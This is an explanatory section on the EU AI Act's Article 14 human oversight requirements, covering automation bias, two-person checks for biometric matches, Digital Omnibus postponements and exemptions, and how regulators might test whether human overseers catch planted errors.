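
### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

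Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A company could add a warning about the bias and change nothing else. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The employer, for example, decides how many other tasks an official has to do, and competing tasks made people miss failures in the flight simulator.

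For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly accept 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. The actual share may be higher, because a close resemblance could fool both people. EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

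The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

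| System | Duty to tell people it is AI | Human oversight duty |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Since August 2026, unless obvious | None under Article 14, unless its intended use is high-risk |
| Chatbot that screens job applicants | Since August 2026, unless obvious | Article 14, from December 2027 |
| Humanoid robot that serves the public | Since August 2026, unless obvious | If high-risk, through the machinery rules, by August 2028 |
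| Robot in a closed factory | None under Article 50 | If high-risk, through the machinery rules, by August 2028 |
| Safety software in a power grid | None under Article 50 | Article 14, from December 2027 |
| New software that assesses benefit claims | Separate duty to tell claimants, from December 2027 | Article 14, from December 2027 |

The Omnibus removed machinery, including robots, from the AI Act's direct duties. The European Union has instead instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. Robot makers will then have one set of rules to follow, but how well those rules provide for human oversight depends on a text the Commission has yet to adopt.

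The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether much infrastructure software counts as high-risk. Software meant only to improve efficiency or convenience does not have a safety function. A program that reduces a power grid's running costs could therefore fall outside Article 14, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

Long-lived infrastructure may escape the new duties for years. A company that puts one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus also weakened a training duty. Organisations used to have to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

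Regulators will also have to decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that this is hard to test with traditional compliance methods. An inspector can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but can't check so directly whether an official would notice a wrong decision. One option is to plant known errors among real cases, as in the test of Claude Code, and remove any that get through before they affect anyone. The test has to include enough errors to be informative, because if an official catches 14 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.
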